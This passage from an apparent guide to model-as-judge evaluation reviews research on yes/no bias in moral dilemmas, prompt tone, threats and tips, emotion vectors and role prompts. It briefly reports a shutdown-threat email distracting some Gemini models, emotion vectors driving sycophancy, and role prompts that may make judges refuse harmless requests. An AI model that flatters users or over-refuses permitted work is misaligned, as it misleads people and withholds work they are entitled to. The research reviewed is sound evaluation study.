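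In this design, "no" always means doing nothing, so a model biased toward the word "no" would get the same score as one biased toward inaction. Adding a question such as "Will you let your friend go ahead?", where "yes" means doing nothing, would help separate the two biases.

Lee and colleagues also tried four changes to the prompt. On average, double noes became less common when the model reasoned first or stated a moral principle before answering, and more common when it argued against its own first answer or imagined the reversed situation. The first two changes made answers more consistent but also produced more double yeses. A low rate of double noes can be misleading. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate, but it answered "yes" to both versions of 22.7% of the dilemmas, more than any other model.

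### The order and names of the options

A choice between two options raises a similar problem, because one option has to come first and each needs a label. In *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, Brucks and Toubia (2025) asked GPT-4 which of two sets of items, such as countries, was closer to a third set. They filled the sets at random and tried every combination of order and labels, so an unbiased model would choose the first option half the time and each label half the time.

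GPT-4 chose the first option 63% of the time. When the options were labeled with letters, it chose B over C 74% of the time. Replacing the letters with symbols weakened its preference for a label, but raised how often it chose the first option from 54% to 73%. Without the letters, GPT-4 seems to have relied more on the order of the options.

The direction of the question also mattered. GPT-4 chose the first option 70% of the time when asked which set was closer, and 56% of the time when asked which was farther away. Asking for an explanation reduced both biases but did not remove them. The most biased prompt labeled the sets A, B and C in that order and asked which was closer to A, which is how many people would write it by default. GPT-4 answered B 92% of the time.

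In a second experiment with single words, Brucks and Toubia added a sentence saying that they had randomized the order and labels, but this didn't help. GPT-4 chose the first option 63.8% of the time with this sentence, compared with 64.3% across all the prompts. Llama 3.1 began to favor the second option instead.

These experiments used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and the effect sizes probably differ in current models. But the choice of labels can affect conclusions about a model's values. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral choices changed when "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)", and concluded that earlier findings about those choices did not hold up.

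### Separating word, position and verdict

A reversed question can reveal a bias without identifying its cause. A model that answers "no" to both "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" may favor the word "no", favor whichever option comes last in "yes or no", or be reluctant to affirm any statement. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) uses prompts that separate these causes.

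Huang used 20 moral dilemmas about subjects such as lifeboats, ransom and assisted dying. In each, one option causes harm or breaks a rule for a greater good, and the other keeps to the rule. Ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google answered about 1.35 million prompts, in 23 configurations that differed mainly in their reasoning settings. The main results cover 18 dilemmas, because some models refused to answer the other two.

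The basic pair of prompts differs in one word: "Do you APPROVE" or "Do you OPPOSE" the harmful course. Let p₊ be the probability that the model supports this course when supporting it means answering "yes", as with "approve". Let p₋ be the probability that it supports the course when supporting it means answering "no", as with "oppose". Then:

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

The first quantity, z, estimates the model's stance from −1 (always against the course) to 1 (always for it). The second, b, is the bias, which is positive if the model leans toward "yes" and negative if it leans toward "no".

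| Model's behavior | p₊ | p₋ | z | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild support, no bias | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Mild support, leans toward "yes" | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Always answers "no" | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

In the second row, the model answers "yes" to the "approve" question 90% of the time but "no" to the "oppose" question only 50% of the time. Adding these two probabilities and subtracting 1 gives z = 0.9 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.4, the same stance as in the first row. Subtracting the second probability from the first gives b = 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Someone who asked only the "approve" question would think the support was much stronger than it is.

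The bias b still combines the effect of a word with the effect of its position. To separate them, Huang also reversed the order of the permitted replies, from "yes or no" to "no or yes". This reverses the sign of the position effect but leaves the word effect unchanged, so the average of the two biases is the word effect and half their difference is the position effect.

With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −0.91 when "yes" came first, so it answered "no" almost regardless of the question. Huang attributes −0.70 of this to the word "no" and −0.21 to its position as the last option. When "no" comes first, the position effect favors "yes", so the bias should shrink to −0.70 + 0.21 = −0.49. These estimates are somewhat less certain than most of the others because Huang could read fewer complete sets of Sonnet's replies than planned.

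A model that answers "yes" too often could be favoring the word itself or the affirmative verdict it expresses. Huang next replaced the words with labels, for example "A" for yes and "B" for no. The eight versions of the prompt covered every combination of the two questions (one about approving, one about opposing), the two meanings of the letters and the two orders. Averaging over them cancels any preference for a letter or a position. Huang uses the term "verdict attachment" for a remaining tendency to affirm too often on both questions.

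| Model, reasoning off | Simple bias | From the word | From position | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

GPT-5.6-Luna looks like one of the least biased models in a simple test with reversed yes/no questions, but it had the largest verdict attachment of all when the labels were neutral. This may be because a pull toward affirming and a pull away from the word "yes" cancel each other out in yes/no replies, or the lettered format may cause a bias that isn't there when the model answers in words. Luna's attachment was between 0.16 and 0.42 for every set of labels and every reasoning setting that Huang tested, so the result was not specific to the labels A and B.

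However, the attachment depends on the words "approve" and "oppose". When Huang rewrote the whole question to ask about one course of action or the other, Luna's attachment fell to between 0.07 and 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero, and a pull toward "no" of −0.29 appeared instead. The +0.42 therefore describes how Luna responds to one kind of question and may be a poor guide to how it responds to others.

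Reasoning reduced some of these effects. Sonnet 4.5's simple bias moved 0.70 closer to zero with reasoning on. Luna's verdict attachment fell from 0.42 with no reasoning to 0.32 at low effort and 0.22 at high effort, while its simple bias stayed between −0.07 and −0.09. A developer who checked only the simple bias would have missed Luna's improvement. Models also don't always reason when asked. At low effort, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote no reasoning on 99.1% of calls.

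### Why easy cases hide the problem

Like rewording, the form of a question seems to matter most in close calls. Huang describes this with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability:

p₊ = σ((θ + m) / s) and p₋ = σ((θ − m) / s), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ is the model's stance on the dilemma, which Huang measures separately with ratings. The offset m is how far the form of the question pushes the model toward one reply. The width s is how gradually the model moves from rejecting a course of action to supporting it as its stance changes, so a small s means an abrupt switch.

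Suppose m is 0.2 and s is 0.1. For a dilemma with a stance of 0.1, p₊ is σ(3) and p₋ is σ(−1). For a clear case with a stance of 0.8, they are σ(10) and σ(6).

| Stance θ | p₊ | p₋ | Bias b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.953 | 0.269 | 0.684 |
| 0.8 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

The offset is the same in both rows, but the bias almost disappears in the second. A developer who tests this judge only on clear cases will see almost no bias, then discover the problem on borderline cases, where a reliable judge is most useful.

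Two models with small measured biases show the difference. GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning off was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, so a large offset would probably have shown up. Its estimated offset for the word was −0.03, with a plausible range of −0.12 to 0.09. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three dilemmas, and the fitted curves suggest sizable offsets toward the word "no" and toward the first option.

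The results on dilemmas about action and inaction are consistent with this pattern. Lee and colleagues selected their 218 dilemmas from a larger pool by having a model answer each one as five kinds of moral philosopher and keeping those on which the answers differed. The eight tested models gave double noes on about 30% of the selected dilemmas and 12% of the rejected ones.

Huang also tested the curve's predictions on ten new dilemmas with Claude Haiku 4.5. The predicted word effect was −0.44 and the observed effect was −0.49. The predicted position effect was −0.37 and the observed effect was −0.32. Predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 for the word and 0.39 for position, and reusing the old average would have predicted the position effect better. The curve explains why the choice of items matters, but it isn't a dependable way to correct a single verdict.

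### Ways around a yes/no answer

One remedy is to ask for ratings. Huang had each model rate how acceptable both courses of action were, rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1, and subtracted one from the other. If a model gives one course 7 out of 10 and the other 4 out of 10, its stance is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. Huang averaged the results from 24 versions of the rating prompt, which differed in wording, scale and scale direction. The stance typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 between versions, while the biases in yes/no answers reached 0.91. Ratings have their own problems with scales, but in this test they depended much less on the form of the question than yes/no answers did.

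A developer who needs a yes/no verdict can ask the question both ways and combine the replies, as z does. The model's pull toward a word affects both probabilities but shifts the stance in opposite directions, so it largely cancels. Asking with the options in both orders largely cancels the effect of position in the same way. If the two replies conflict, the developer can have a person decide.

Brucks and Toubia took the majority answer across all 32 of their prompts for each group of sets. GPT-4 then chose the second set over the third 50.01% of the time, and Llama 3.1 did so 50.06%. This result is only limited evidence for combining prompts, because the prompts treated the two sets symmetrically and coin tosses would also give about 50%. A further test with single words gives better evidence. In that test, combining the prompts also made GPT-4's answers more accurate, by a rough automatic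 estimate of similarity.

Huang's third remedy removes the fixed replies ("yes", "no" or a letter). The model reads the dilemma and writes in its own words what it would do. A second model then reads this text and records which course the first model chose, or that it made no clear choice. The second model only has to identify the first model's decision, not judge the dilemma itself.

Huang collected 23,035 such responses and had models from two developers transcribe the choice each one made. The transcribers agreed on 99.3% of responses, and all 159 disagreements were about whether a response had made a choice. Both found a clear choice in 97.5% of responses, so models rarely avoided the question. Huang also checked 120 difficult cases without seeing the transcribers' labels, and nearly always agreed with them about which option a response had chosen, but less often about whether it had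 chosen one.

The transcribed decisions had a median correlation of 0.87 with both the ratings and the balanced yes/no answers. This close agreement between three different methods suggests that the models have fairly stable stances that a single yes/no question can misrepresent. But a constant offset between the methods would not affect the correlation.

Free text requires an extra model call for each item, and Huang tested it only on moral decisions. A developer could try the same approach for toxicity by having one model describe what is wrong with a comment and another turn the description into a label. The second step might be harder for toxicity, because "slightly rude" doesn't convert to a yes or no as easily as "I would pay the ransom".

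### Consistent answers and human answers

None of these remedies uses human judgments, so they can make a judge more consistent without making it agree more with people. Huang compared the models' ratings with the choices people made in the earlier study by Cheung and colleagues. The squared correlation averaged 0.52, so people's choices accounted for about half of the variation in a model's stances across the dilemmas. It ranged from 0.32 to 0.72 for individual configurations. This is only a rough comparison, because the people chose between courses of action while the models rated them.

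The models also disagree with one another. On a dilemma about Rwanda, Gemini 3 Flash had a stance of +0.99 and GPT-5.6-Luna with reasoning off had one of −0.99. Each model's ratings barely changed when Huang reworded the prompt. About 40% of people chose the course that Gemini favored, which corresponds to −0.19 on the same scale.

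## Does the tone of the prompt matter?

A developer can give a judge the same criteria politely or rudely, and can add a threat, an offer of money or a demand to be strict. People share a lot of advice about which of these works. Most of the evidence comes from models answering exam questions, so it concerns their accuracy more than their verdicts.

### Popular advice and early studies

In a May 2025 interview, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that "all models tend to do better if you threaten them", according to The Singju Post's *Transcript of Sergey Brin's Interview at All-In Live from Miami*. Researchers at the Wharton business school, quoted by Search Engine Journal, called offering the model a tip "a commonly shared tactic".

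*Large Language Models Understand and Can be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (2023) introduced EmotionPrompt, a method that adds emotional sentences to a prompt to try to improve the answers. In 2024, Yin and colleagues compared polite and rude prompts in English, Chinese and Japanese, and found that rudeness often made results worse but extreme politeness didn't reliably improve them. GPT-4 showed no clear pattern, scoring 76.5% with the rudest of eight prompts and 75.8% with the politest.

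*Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025) found the opposite for GPT-4o on 50 multiple-choice questions. One very polite prompt began "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" and one very rude prompt began "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" Accuracy rose steadily from 80.8% with very polite prompts to 84.8% with very rude ones.

Two larger tests followed. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (Cai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of prefixes with three models and 1,446 exam questions from six subjects. Dobariya and Kumar (2026) repeated their test in a follow-up, also titled *Mind Your Tone*, and added 570 questions from 57 subjects.

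| Study | Questions | Model | Better tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dobariya and Kumar, October 2025 | 50 | GPT-4o | Very rude, by 4.0 points |
| Cai and colleagues, December 2025 | 1,446 | GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Scout | Very polite, by 0.3 to 1.4 points |
| Dobariya and Kumar, May 2026 | The same 50 | GPT-4o | Very rude, by 0.4 points |
| | 570 | GPT-4o | Very rude, by 0.2 points |
| | 570 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | No difference |
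| | 570 | GPT-5-nano | Very polite, by 2.3 points |
| | 570 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Very polite, by 5.6 points |

### Two questions out of fifty

The four-point gap in the first row is a difference of two questions out of 50. In each run, GPT-4o answered 40 or 41 questions correctly with the very polite prompts and 41 to 43 with the very rude ones.

Dobariya and Kumar ran every prompt ten times, and their statistical tests compared the runs. Repeating the runs averages out random variation in the model's answers, so the tests can show that GPT-4o did slightly better on these 50 questions when the prompts were rude. But because every run used the same questions, more runs wouldn't help predict how the model would do on others. Suppose rudeness changed two answers, both from wrong to right. If a coin toss decided whether each change helped or hurt, both would still go in the same direction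 half the time. Testing more questions would make it easier to distinguish a general effect of rudeness from this kind of chance, but repeating the same 50 a thousand times would not.

ChatGPT also wrote the questions and the answer key. The gap is so small that one mistake in the key could account for half of it.

When Dobariya and Kumar repeated the test in February 2026, the gap shrank to 0.4 points, and the neutral prompts fell from third of five to last. OpenAI may have changed GPT-4o in the meantime, but either way the original result is a poor guide to writing prompts now.

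### Larger tests

Cai and colleagues measured uncertainty across questions, which is the right method for predicting results on new questions. They compared three tones in pairs for each model and subject, for a total of 54 comparisons. Only four showed a significant difference, and we would expect about three by chance. In all four, the model scored higher with the neutral prompt, three times against the very rude prompt and once against the very polite one. The clearest loss appeared when they combined the three humanities subjects, where Llama 4 Scout scored 1.9 points lower with very rude prompts than with neutral ones (plausible range 0.7 to 3.1 points).

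The follow-up by Dobariya and Kumar found much larger effects in some cheaper models. Its prompts included threats such as "Answer this question, or you will face your death." Brin's claim held for only one of the four models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 1.3 points higher with threats than with neutral prompts. With threats, GPT-4o scored 2.1 points lower, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite 6.7 points lower and GPT-5-nano 11.1 points lower. Flattery lowered Flash Lite's score even more than threats did, by 10.4 points. Flash Lite gave the same answers on every run, so Dobariya and Kumar compared its results question by question. Both drops are far too large to be due to chance.

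They suggest that tone may switch a model between quick and careful reasoning, but describe this idea as speculative. In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Dobariya (2026) later tested the same four models with new prefixes of similar length, and asked them to reason step by step before answering. On 570 questions from the same 57 subjects, no model's accuracy varied by more than 3.0 points between tones, and GPT-5-nano did slightly better with a threat than with the neutral prefix. The large losses in the earlier test may therefore depend on those particular threats, or on the model answering without written reasoning.

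### Large swings on single questions

The tone of a prompt can have little effect on average accuracy but a large effect on single questions. The Wharton study *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 198 very hard science questions. Each model answered every question 100 times after "Please answer the following question" and 100 times after "I order you to answer the following question". Overall results were similar, although the share of questions that GPT-4o-mini answered correctly in most runs was about six percentage points higher with the polite prompt. On some single questions, GPT-4o's accuracy was as much as 61 points higher with one prompt, and on others it was as much as 63 points higher with the other.

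These differences almost cancel out, changing GPT-4o's average accuracy over the 198 questions by only 0.4 points. The report lists the ten largest in each direction.

With 100 runs per prompt, random variation can't explain a 60-point gap on one question, but politeness may not explain it either. Neutral paraphrases can also reverse a model's judgment when it is nearly evenly split, and Meincke and colleagues tried only one polite prompt and one commanding prompt. To show that tone was responsible, they would need to test several prompts of each kind and find a consistent difference between the two groups.

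Their August report, *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?*, tested five models with eight additions to the prompt, including a trillion-dollar tip, a threat to kick a puppy and a statement that the answer was important for the user's career. None reliably improved average accuracy. One of them, an instruction to act as an expert who needed money for a parent's cancer treatment, raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy on engineering questions by almost 10 points but had no such effect on the other models.

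Another addition was a fake email warning that the model would be shut down unless it answered correctly every time. On the engineering questions, the email sharply lowered the accuracy of two Gemini models, which often responded to it instead of answering the question. A long threat could distract a judge from the item in the same way.

Single questions moved by up to 36 points in this report, but these swings are weaker evidence than those from March. Each prompt had only 25 runs per question. If a model gets a question right half the time, the standard deviation of the difference between two identical prompts is about 14 points:

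√(0.5 × 0.5 / 25 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 25) = 0.14

Across thousands of combinations of model, prompt and question, some differences of 36 points would occur by chance.

Meincke and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which questions a prompt would help a model answer. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, tried to predict this for emotional prompts. They first put a short sentence expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise before questions from six benchmarks. Most changes in accuracy were close to zero. On medical questions, replacing "I am angry" with "I am extremely angry" made little difference. Sentences written by people gave much the same results as sentences written by GPT-4o.

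They then trained a small network to choose an emotion for each question. On five benchmarks, its choices did at least as well as the average fixed emotion, and often better. This suggests a prompt's effect on a question is partly predictable. However, they didn't train a similar network to choose among six unemotional sentences, so the gain may come from picking a suitable wording, whatever its emotion.

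Their results on grade-school mathematics also suggest that wording matters more than emotion. Adding an emotional sentence before, within or after the problem changed accuracy by at most 1.8 points in four models. Paraphrasing the problem lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 7.8 points, though some paraphrases may have made the problems less clear.

### The length and style of replies

Tone affects the length of a reply more than its accuracy. In the test by Kumar and Dobariya, GPT-4o's replies averaged 223 tokens with the rude prefix and 291 with the flattering one. Flash Lite's averaged 1,222 tokens with the neutral prefix and 2,195 with the polite one. But the rude prefix also told the model not to give "any extra text", and the polite one asked it to evaluate the question carefully. Those instructions probably account for some of the difference in length.

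Flash Lite answered 25 questions correctly with the neutral prefix but incorrectly with the rude one. In about 20 of these, it chose a plausible wrong option, often after taking a shortcut in its reasoning. Its score fell by 17 questions, so it must have answered about eight others correctly with the rude prefix but incorrectly with the neutral one. Tone might also affect how a model judge reasons before it gives a verdict, but Kumar and Dobariya tested only exam questions.

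In *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) instead collected 22,500 open-ended replies from five models in English, Hindi and Spanish. Each reply's score, from 0 to 1, is the average of eight automatic measures, such as readability, grammar and the similarity of neighboring sentences. The table averages the scores over the five models.

| Style of prompt | English | Hindi | Spanish |
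|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 0.595 | 0.511 | 0.503 |
| Deferential | 0.598 | 0.547 | 0.522 |
| Plain command | 0.628 | 0.530 | 0.544 |
| Blunt or challenging | 0.599 | 0.517 | 0.589 |
| Condescending | 0.609 | 0.503 | 0.552 |

Mehta and colleagues report that politeness improves replies by up to 11%. That figure appears to come from Llama 3 in English, which scored 0.639 after a polite conversation and 0.578 after a rude one. In the current prompt, however, plain commands did best in English, deferential wording in Hindi and blunt wording in Spanish.

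None of the eight measures checks whether a reply is correct. One of them compares the reply with the prompt, so an insult in the prompt could change the score even if the reply stayed the same. The grammar checker and the readability formula were designed for English, so the Hindi and Spanish results are hard to interpret.

### Telling a judge to be harsh

The studies above of politeness, threats and tips measured exam accuracy or the style of replies. None compared a judge's verdicts with human ratings, so they can't show whether a judge agrees with people more when its prompt is polite than when it is rude.

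Asking the judge to be strict is more likely to affect its verdicts because this is an instruction about how to grade. In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Overton had the open model gpt-oss-120b grade the explanations four models gave for their sentiment labels. The first prompt already asked for "very critical" evaluations, but most scores were close to the maximum of 5. Overton then added three lines telling the judge to be a harsh but fair evaluator. The table shows the average coherence scores.

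| Model that wrote the explanations | Original prompt | Harsh prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command A | 4.89 | 4.50 | −0.39 |
| Phi 4 | 4.87 | 4.41 | −0.46 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.86 | 3.63 | −1.23 |
| Gemma 3 | 4.84 | 4.31 | −0.53 |

Harshness lowered some scores more than others, which changed the ranking. gpt-oss-120b fell from third place to last when it judged its own explanations. The effect also depended on the criterion. Relevance scores stayed at or just below 5.00 for all four models.

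Overton prefers the harsh prompt because it spreads the scores out more, which could help a developer tell good explanations from mediocre ones. But there were no human ratings, so the extra spread may reflect real flaws or invented ones. gpt-oss-120b may have scored lower because its explanations had weaknesses that the judge missed under the original prompt, or because the harsh prompt made the judge unfair to them.

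A strict prompt can also lead a model to wrongly accept fewer answers but wrongly reject more, as longer prompts did in the test by Vaugrante and Hagendorff. A developer who adds "be harsh" should therefore check for both kinds of error on items that people have labeled. An instruction to be lenient needs the same check, since it could lead the model to accept more bad answers as well as more good ones.

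### Emotional wording and emotion features

Emotional wording can affect a model's moral verdict. Zhao and colleagues cite *Outraged AI* (2025), in which emotionally charged descriptions led models to punish unfair behavior more severely. This doesn't necessarily mean that the models judged badly, because emotional wording can also add relevant facts. "My neighbor cut down the tree my late father planted" is more emotional than "My neighbor cut down a tree", but it also describes a greater loss. Adding "I'm furious" to both versions would change the feeling the user expresses without changing the loss.

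Their own results hint that emotion matters more for social questions. The changes in accuracy varied most on SocialIQA, a benchmark about people's intentions and everyday interactions. But no emotion helped consistently. The questions also have answer keys, so they test social understanding more than moral judgment.

Research on the inside of a model suggests how emotional wording could affect a choice. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had it write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, then recorded its internal state as it processed the stories. For each emotion, they calculated a vector, which represents a direction in that state:

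emotion vector = average state for that emotion − average state across all emotions

They also removed patterns that appeared in unemotional text. The resulting vectors responded to the meaning of users' messages. For example, when a user reported taking a painkiller, changing only the dose from safe to dangerous altered the vectors' activity.

To test whether the vectors affect choices, Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between pairs of 64 activities and turned the results into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. They then added an emotion vector to the model's internal state while it processed half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised those activities by an average of 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, the chance of choosing an option with a lead of d points is

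P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

If Claude would otherwise choose an activity half the time, it would therefore choose it about 77% of the time with the first change and 15% with the second. The researchers also report that emotion vectors affect sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. These findings are about the model's behavior and don't imply that it feels anything.

This could plausibly explain how emotional wording changes a verdict, but the experiment differs from ordinary prompting. The researchers added vectors half as large as the model's typical internal state, which may affect the model much more strongly than a rude sentence does. They also applied the vectors to the options, while a developer's tone usually appears in the instructions.

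The emotion vectors mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the text the model is currently processing, rather than a lasting mood. This might help explain why an insult before a long exam question often has little effect, although the model can still draw on earlier parts of the prompt. Researchers could test whether the vectors affect judgments by measuring them while Claude judges the same items with calm and angry instructions. If removing the difference in the vectors also removed the difference in the verdicts, the vectors would be a likely cause.

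## Does telling a model to be an expert or an impartial judge help?

Many judging prompts begin with a role instruction, such as "You are an impartial judge" or "You are an experienced teacher". Model makers have encouraged the practice. At the end of 2025, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues noted in *Playing Pretend* that Google's Vertex AI guide listed assigning a role as a best practice. Anthropic's documentation had a template that began "You are an expert AI tax analyst", and OpenAI's developer materials suggested "You are a world-class Python developer". *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) also recommends that social scientists who use models to label texts include a short role to guide the model's style, tone and interpretation of the task.

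A role adds no facts about the item, but it could still affect the verdict. Suppose a judge has to accept or reject the answer "Yes, just fry it until it's hot" to the question about rice left out overnight. "You are a food safety inspector" implies that safety is a criterion, which the rest of the prompt may not mention, and it may also make the judge stricter. "You are a friendly neighbor" might mainly change the tone of the explanation. "You are a tax lawyer" could lead the model to refuse because the question is outside its supposed expertise. The expected effect of "You are an impartial judge" is less obvious, since it specifies neither a criterion nor a level of strictness.

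### Expert roles and exam questions

Telling a model to "act as a ..." became popular advice soon after ChatGPT appeared. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 papers that used roles to improve a model's performance. Fifteen of them tested only OpenAI models, and some never compared prompts that assigned a role with prompts that didn't. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) reports that a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues (not the group behind MT-Bench) tried 162 roles and found no reliable benefit.

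Newer models give much the same result. In the fourth report of the Wharton series, Basil and colleagues tested six models on 198 graduate-level science questions and 300 questions about engineering, law and chemistry. Each model answered every question 25 times with each prompt. The roles included a "world-class expert" in various fields, a layperson, a young child and a four-year-old who thinks the moon is made of cheese.

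No expert role reliably improved any model's accuracy on the science questions, even when the expertise matched the subject. On the other set of questions, only Gemini 2.0 Flash gained from expert roles, and the engineering expert role raised its accuracy by 8.9 percentage points. Roles with little knowledge often lowered accuracy, and the toddler role did so in four of the six models, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. But Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 9.8 points higher on the science questions as a young child, an odd result that is not surprising among dozens of comparisons.

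The baseline in this test partly assigned a role too, because its standard system message called the model "a very intelligent assistant". The results therefore show that an expert role adds little to a prompt that already describes the model as intelligent. Many developers would also add an expert role to this kind of prompt.

A mismatched role can make a model refuse to answer. When Basil and colleagues assigned Gemini 2.5 Flash the role of an expert in an unrelated field, it refused in an average of 10.6 of the 25 runs per question, usually on the grounds that it lacked the relevant knowledge. A model judge assigned the wrong profession could likewise leave many items without a verdict.

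Luz de Araujo and colleagues found slightly better results for expert roles in nine open models on 27 tasks covering factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Depending on the model and the kind of expert, the role helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks. Llama 3.1 70B did best, improving on 37% of tasks with a fairly specialized expert role and getting worse on none. With a very specialized role, Gemma 2 27B got worse on 22% of tasks and improved on half as many.

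They also tested details that shouldn't matter, such as "Your name is Gustavo" or "Your favorite color is green". In some cases, these lowered accuracy by almost 30 points. That figure comes from the worst of the twelve names or six colors on a task. If each of twelve names were equally likely to raise or lower accuracy, at least one would lower it more than 99.9% of the time:

1 − (1/2)¹² = 0.9998

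This measure will therefore almost always show some loss, but chance alone is a poor explanation for a loss of 30 points. The researchers used fixed text patterns to find the answers in the models' replies, so part of the loss could come from answers in an unexpected form. Their attempts to make models ignore the irrelevant details worked only with the largest models.

### When a role lowers accuracy

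Hu and colleagues found a more consistent drop in accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions about general knowledge. Accuracy was 71.6% without a role, 68.0% with a short expert role, and 66.3% with a long one. They suggest that a role puts the model into an instruction-following mode, which interferes with recalling facts. They didn't test this directly, and the results for individual models suggest a different explanation.

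The table compares each model's default prompt with roles that Hu and colleagues matched to the task. MT-Bench is the set of open-ended questions from 2023, with answers scored from 1 to 10. The last column is an average over three collections of harmful requests.

| Model | MMLU accuracy | MT-Bench score | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.7% → 69.0% | 7.56 → 7.53 | 60.3% → 67.3% |
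| Mistral 7B | 59.8% → 58.4% | 8.74 → 7.16 | 85.5% → 87.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4% → 46.3% | 7.23 → 7.46 | 52.9% → 62.0% |

Llama's accuracy on social science questions fell from 77.3% to 21.8%. Each MMLU question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%, and a model that had only lost access to some facts should do at least that well. The lower score suggests that Llama was replying in a form the scoring program couldn't read, or choosing the same letter too often. If this happened with a judge, a developer could detect and fix the formatting problem.

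### Do roles improve "alignment"?

Hu and colleagues also conclude that expert roles consistently improve tasks that depend on alignment, by which they mean safety, tone, format and people's preferences. The evidence is strongest for safety. A detailed "Safety Monitor" role raised refusals on JailbreakBench, a collection of harmful requests, from 53.2% to 70.9%, and a very short version raised them by about half as much. Refusals also rose in all three models in the table. Two other models, trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek R1, refused almost nothing with or without a role.

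These scores count only refusals, so they can't show whether the role also made the models refuse harmless requests. A judge with the same role might flag a larger number of both dangerous and harmless responses.

The evidence for preferences is much weaker. Matched expert roles raised the average MT-Bench score in only two of the five models tested, and Mistral's score fell sharply. Llama was one of the two that improved, but its average over all twelve roles was 7.42, close to the 7.46 for the matched experts, so most of its gain didn't depend on having the right expertise.

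These scores also came from another model, Qwen3 32B, rather than from people, and that model may reward formatting. In one example, an email to a supervisor rose from 7 to 9 when the role led the model to add a subject line, a polite greeting and a list of specific questions. The email may well be better, but Hu and colleagues say that a science role produced a structure that "better matches LLM-judge's expectations". To show that roles make answers more human-aligned, they would need human ratings of the same answers. The models tested were also all small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters in the main comparison.

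Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, looked separately at the qualities that an overall score combines. GPT-4o mini answered 1,140 questions in six fields, including medicine and finance, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers from 1 to 5 without being told which prompt had produced them.

| Prompt | Depth | Clarity | Average of six qualities |
|---|---|---|---|
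| No role | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.39 |
| General expert in the field | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.37 |
| Best match from 38 detailed roles | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.38 |

The roles made answers deeper but less clear, and the two changes nearly canceled out in the average. Roles helped slightly when users wanted advice, for example about chest pain, but made answers worse when users wanted an explanation, such as how interest rates affect inflation. The loss of clarity isn't surprising for the detailed roles, because Xiao and colleagues wrote them to encourage professional terminology. The much simpler general expert prompt caused only about half the loss.

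In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) used tasks from real conversations in which users had assigned the model a role. One user asked it to act as a cardiologist and write a hospital guideline on heart failure. The researchers removed the role from a copy of each request and added the same checkable rules to both versions, such as "no commas" or a required opening.

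When given the role, six of the eight models scored 7.7 to 19.8 points higher out of 100 for expert depth, as rated by a model judge. Scores barely changed for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B. But compliance with the added rules fell by 17 to 30 points across all eight models. A program checked compliance, so this result doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. The conversations lasted three to five turns, though, so part of the drop could come from conversations developing differently after the role changed the first answer.

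This loss is relevant to the claim that roles help with format. Hu and colleagues mostly measured whether a judge liked an answer's structure, while Ji and colleagues checked whether the answer had the structure the user asked for. A judging prompt needs replies in the requested format because a program has to read the verdict. "Reply with one word" is probably easier to obey than a ban on commas in a medical guideline, but a developer who adds a role should still check whether the program fails to read a larger share of replies.

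### Roles for judges

All the results so far concern models that answer questions. Few studies have directly tested roles on models that judge, and some of the largest comparisons of judging prompts didn't vary the role. These include Vaugrante and Hagendorff's comparison and *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026), which picked the best of 27 essay-marking prompts for each model and tried them on 608 more essays.

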